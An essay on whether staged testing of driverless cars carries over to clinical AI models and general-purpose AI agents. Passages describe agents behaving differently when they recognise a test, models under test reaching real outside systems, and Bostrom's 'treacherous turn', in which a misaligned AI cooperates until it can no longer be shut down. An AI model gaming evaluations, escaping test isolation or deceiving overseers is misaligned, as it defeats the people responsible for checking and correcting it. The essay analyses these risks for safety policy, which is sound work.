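A silent trial can't show whether patients do better, because nobody acts on the predictions. According to *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, Winslow and colleagues tested a tool that warns when hospital patients are deteriorating. They ran it silently for 10 months, introduced it over 2 months, then used it openly for 10 months. Deaths fell significantly among the high- and medium-risk patients it was meant to help, but they also fell among patients who triggered no alerts. Staff training or extra attention to deterioration may therefore explain some or all of the improvement.

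A later stage can separate these effects with a comparison group. If deaths fall from 8% to 6% on wards with alerts and from 8% to 7% on similar wards without them, the alerts account for at most about one percentage point of the drop. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes how a Canadian evaluation of the CHARTwatch warning system used this design. Assigning wards at random would be better, because wards that adopt a tool early may differ from the rest.

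Silent trials suit the kidney model because its prediction doesn't change the scan. They are less informative for a machine whose actions affect what happens next, such as a car whose choices change what other drivers do. A device that sets drug doses has the same problem, since each dose affects the patient's next reading. Withholding the output is a safe fallback only while clinicians can still manage without it.

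Hospitals are less able than car companies to notice failures. If a model wrongly clears a kidney and the infant gets worse, the decline may look like ordinary disease. To catch such errors, the hospital has to follow up the patients the model cleared as well as those it flagged.

### Why general-purpose agents are harder to stage

A company can limit an AI agent's tools, for example by letting it read a calendar but not change it, but limiting the purposes the agent is used for is much harder. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a model asked to write a persuasive email. The model lacks the context to distinguish marketing from an attempt to trick someone into revealing a password, because the attacker carries out the other steps elsewhere. The nearest equivalent in driving is a burglar taking a taxi to a house, which a road test isn't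 expected to detect.

Giving an agent a new tool can also add many more situations than giving a driverless taxi a new district. With a browser and an email account, an agent can reach most of the online services a person can, including some that didn't exist when its developer tested it. London and Danks acknowledge that new contexts are harder to anticipate when a system's uses are more open-ended. Approval then depends more on whether the developer's assumptions about those uses are right.

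Agent tasks are even harder to rank by difficulty than left turns. How hard people find a task is a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the bar exam, but the Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that this reveals little about its ability to practise law. The exam rewards subject knowledge and largely omits practical skills, which are harder to mark. Ranking tasks by length wouldn't put the riskiest last, because deleting the wrong folder takes a second and may do more harm than a bad report that took all day.

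Conditions that seem trivial can matter too, such as the length of a conversation in which every message is simple. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers hadn't expected people to exchange more than a handful of messages with it.

Li and colleagues argued that a car could handle a journey if it handled each encounter safely. That argument is weaker for an agent, because its mistakes can stay in its work. If it copies a wrong figure into a spreadsheet, every later calculation may use that figure. Even an agent with an independent 99% chance of getting each step right has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, as Cummings points out, so passing a test once is weak evidence that a model will pass it again.

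An agent may also behave differently in a test because it recognises the test, which makes a pass much less informative. Testers can reproduce a car fault that appears only in snow by testing the car in snow, but to find a fault that appears only when an agent detects no test, they have to make the test indistinguishable from real use or look for the fault another way, such as by examining the model's internal workings. Realistic tests can also be dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that models under test had reached real outside systems, which shows that developers must also verify that test environments are isolated.

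After release, AI agents have no obvious equivalent of the miles a car drives. A developer could count messages, tasks or hours, but a million recipe requests would reveal little about the risk of letting an agent manage a bank account. People can compare an agent with human workers in one job, such as processing invoices, but not across everything it might do. Many failures also go unrecorded. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports, so it won't include a wrong figure that nobody notices.

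### The case for using cars as a model

London and Danks intended their argument to apply beyond cars. They say that autonomous systems are valuable precisely when the context is vague or it isn't clear what counts as success. A fixed test needs a clear context and a clear definition of success, so it will be least adequate for the systems people most want to make autonomous.

Smith (2022) makes a similar point in *Inside the Pyramid* by comparing components with whole systems. Engineers can list the hazardous ways an aircraft propeller might fail and show that controls prevent each one. No such simple list exists for a car that keeps itself in lane, because hazards also arise from how its parts interact with one another and with traffic. Smith suggests using tests as one kind of evidence in a safety case, perhaps followed by "probation in the field". This reasoning depends on a system's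 complexity, so it applies to an agent at least as well as to a car.

In *Deploying AI*, Cummings applies her lessons from driverless cars to "any kind of algorithmic decision maker". One lesson is that developers have to maintain AI after release because its surroundings change. Her example is a Cruise car that hit the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. Its software had estimated where the bus's rear was from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected correct lidar readings. The kidney model failed in much the same way when its images arrived in a different format, which is good evidence that this lesson carries over. Cummings wants regulators to define operating boundaries for AI systems and issue permits based on them.

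Some of her broader claims are less convincing, including that driverless cars and language models both lack the judgement to deal with uncertainty. Waymo's cars have since had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets they serve. Careful limits and engineering have made any lack of judgement much less dangerous there.

Koopman also uses driverless taxis as an example for other machines, including medical devices and household robots, but he doesn't recommend copying only the test sequence. In *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*, James (2026) quotes him as saying there is "a big misunderstanding that testing gets you safety". He wants developers to understand safety engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and how people interact with computers. Uber's crash in Tempe supports his view, because the company had the track equipment to expose the fault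 but didn't set up the right test.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay extends the comparison furthest, to advanced AI. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned by playing against itself for a few hours. Driverless cars also improved by using experience to collect better data, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round of driving could expand. The essay predicts similar limits wherever mistakes have serious consequences. For example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it an important job.

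### The case against

That prediction depends on organisations insisting on good evidence before they adopt a system. Epic's sepsis tool, which the essay itself discusses, is a counterexample. Kwong and colleagues note that hospitals adopted it widely despite its flaws. Hospitals are cautious buyers with trained staff, so it would be unwise to expect every company that uses an AI agent to do better. The robot example shows what sensible adopters should do, but a regulator might still have to require it.

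The rules for cars may not be enough even for other physical machines. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action*, argue that existing policies for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles don't adequately cover AI systems that learn and act in the physical world. In the GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, Robey explains that engineers could anticipate most of the risks of older robots, so those robots could often just shut down at preset limits. But a robot that responds to many kinds of input in a home or hospital needs several layers of protection.

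The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues against inferring safety from past success. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from a 2014 book, he imagines a future in which driverless vehicles have fewer accidents as their software gets smarter, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a much more general system in isolation. It behaves better as they make it more capable, so they release it, with disastrous results.

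A system whose goals differ from its developers' could cooperate while it is weak, because they would otherwise shut it down, and stop cooperating once they no longer can. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn", and good test results before it would mislead the developers. He adds that the system needn't have planned the turn from the start. For example, a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy can at first do so only by being helpful, but a more capable version might discover that it could implant electrodes in the sponsor's brain. The earlier tests would then no longer predict what the system will do, even though its goal hasn't changed.

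This second version is the stronger objection to staging because it doesn't require any deception during the early tests. When a car moves to a new district, developers can treat the move as a change in conditions and collect new evidence there. Here the system's own ability changes, and the new behaviour may be impossible to observe at any lower level of ability. Staging also needs failures that people can survive and correct, because nobody can use the first serious failure to improve the next stage if it can't be reversed.

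The Knight First Amendment Institute essay treats deception as an engineering problem. It acknowledges that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but argues that developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI to detect deception, and protect the things a bad system might attack. It calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning further research might show that the true risk is zero.

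Bostrom's story is a thought experiment, so it can't show how likely a treacherous turn is, but it does show that a long record of safe driving is almost no evidence on the question. The cars in Waymo's figures had no apparent way to gain by behaving well in Phoenix and badly in Atlanta. A developer who wants to rely on staged tests for a very capable agent needs separate evidence that the agent isn't adjusting its behaviour to pass them, and that its next increase in ability won't change how it pursues its goals.

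### Which parts transfer

The practice of stating limits of use carries over to all these systems, although the limits differ. For the kidney model, they would include the patient's age, the type of scan and the file format. For an agent that pays invoices, they might be a list of approved suppliers and a maximum payment. Software outside the agent should enforce these limits so that the agent can't override them by mistake or on purpose.

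Requiring evidence before each expansion also carries over, as long as the stages are ordered by how much is at risk rather than by supposed difficulty. The invoice agent could begin by drafting payments for a person to approve, then make payments of up to $100 by itself, and later make larger ones. After 3,000 payments with no errors, the zero-event formula gives a 95% upper limit on the error rate of 1 in 1,000. But this holds only if future invoices resemble past ones. A fraudster who learns that nobody reviews payments under $100 can send false invoices for $99, whereas a road junction doesn't change to exploit a car's weaknesses.

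Monitoring after release is also useful for all autonomous systems, but it has to be more active where failures are hard to see. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 payments and 1 in 200 is wrong. If staff check a random 5% of them, they have a 92% chance of finding at least one error. A company that waited for complaints might not hear from suppliers who were overpaid.

The fallback, a safe stop, is much more specific to driving. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files may leave them in a worse state than if it had never started, and it can't take back an email it has sent. Developers therefore have to build in something comparable, such as a delay before each payment or a way to undo each change. Financial markets did something similar after the Flash Crash of 2010 by adding new circuit breakers to curb automated trading.

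Expanding one area at a time also depends on the service being tied to a place. Waymo can open in San Diego without opening in London. A general-purpose agent released to the public becomes available for thousands of uses on the same day, unless its developer withholds each risky permission until it has evidence supporting that use.
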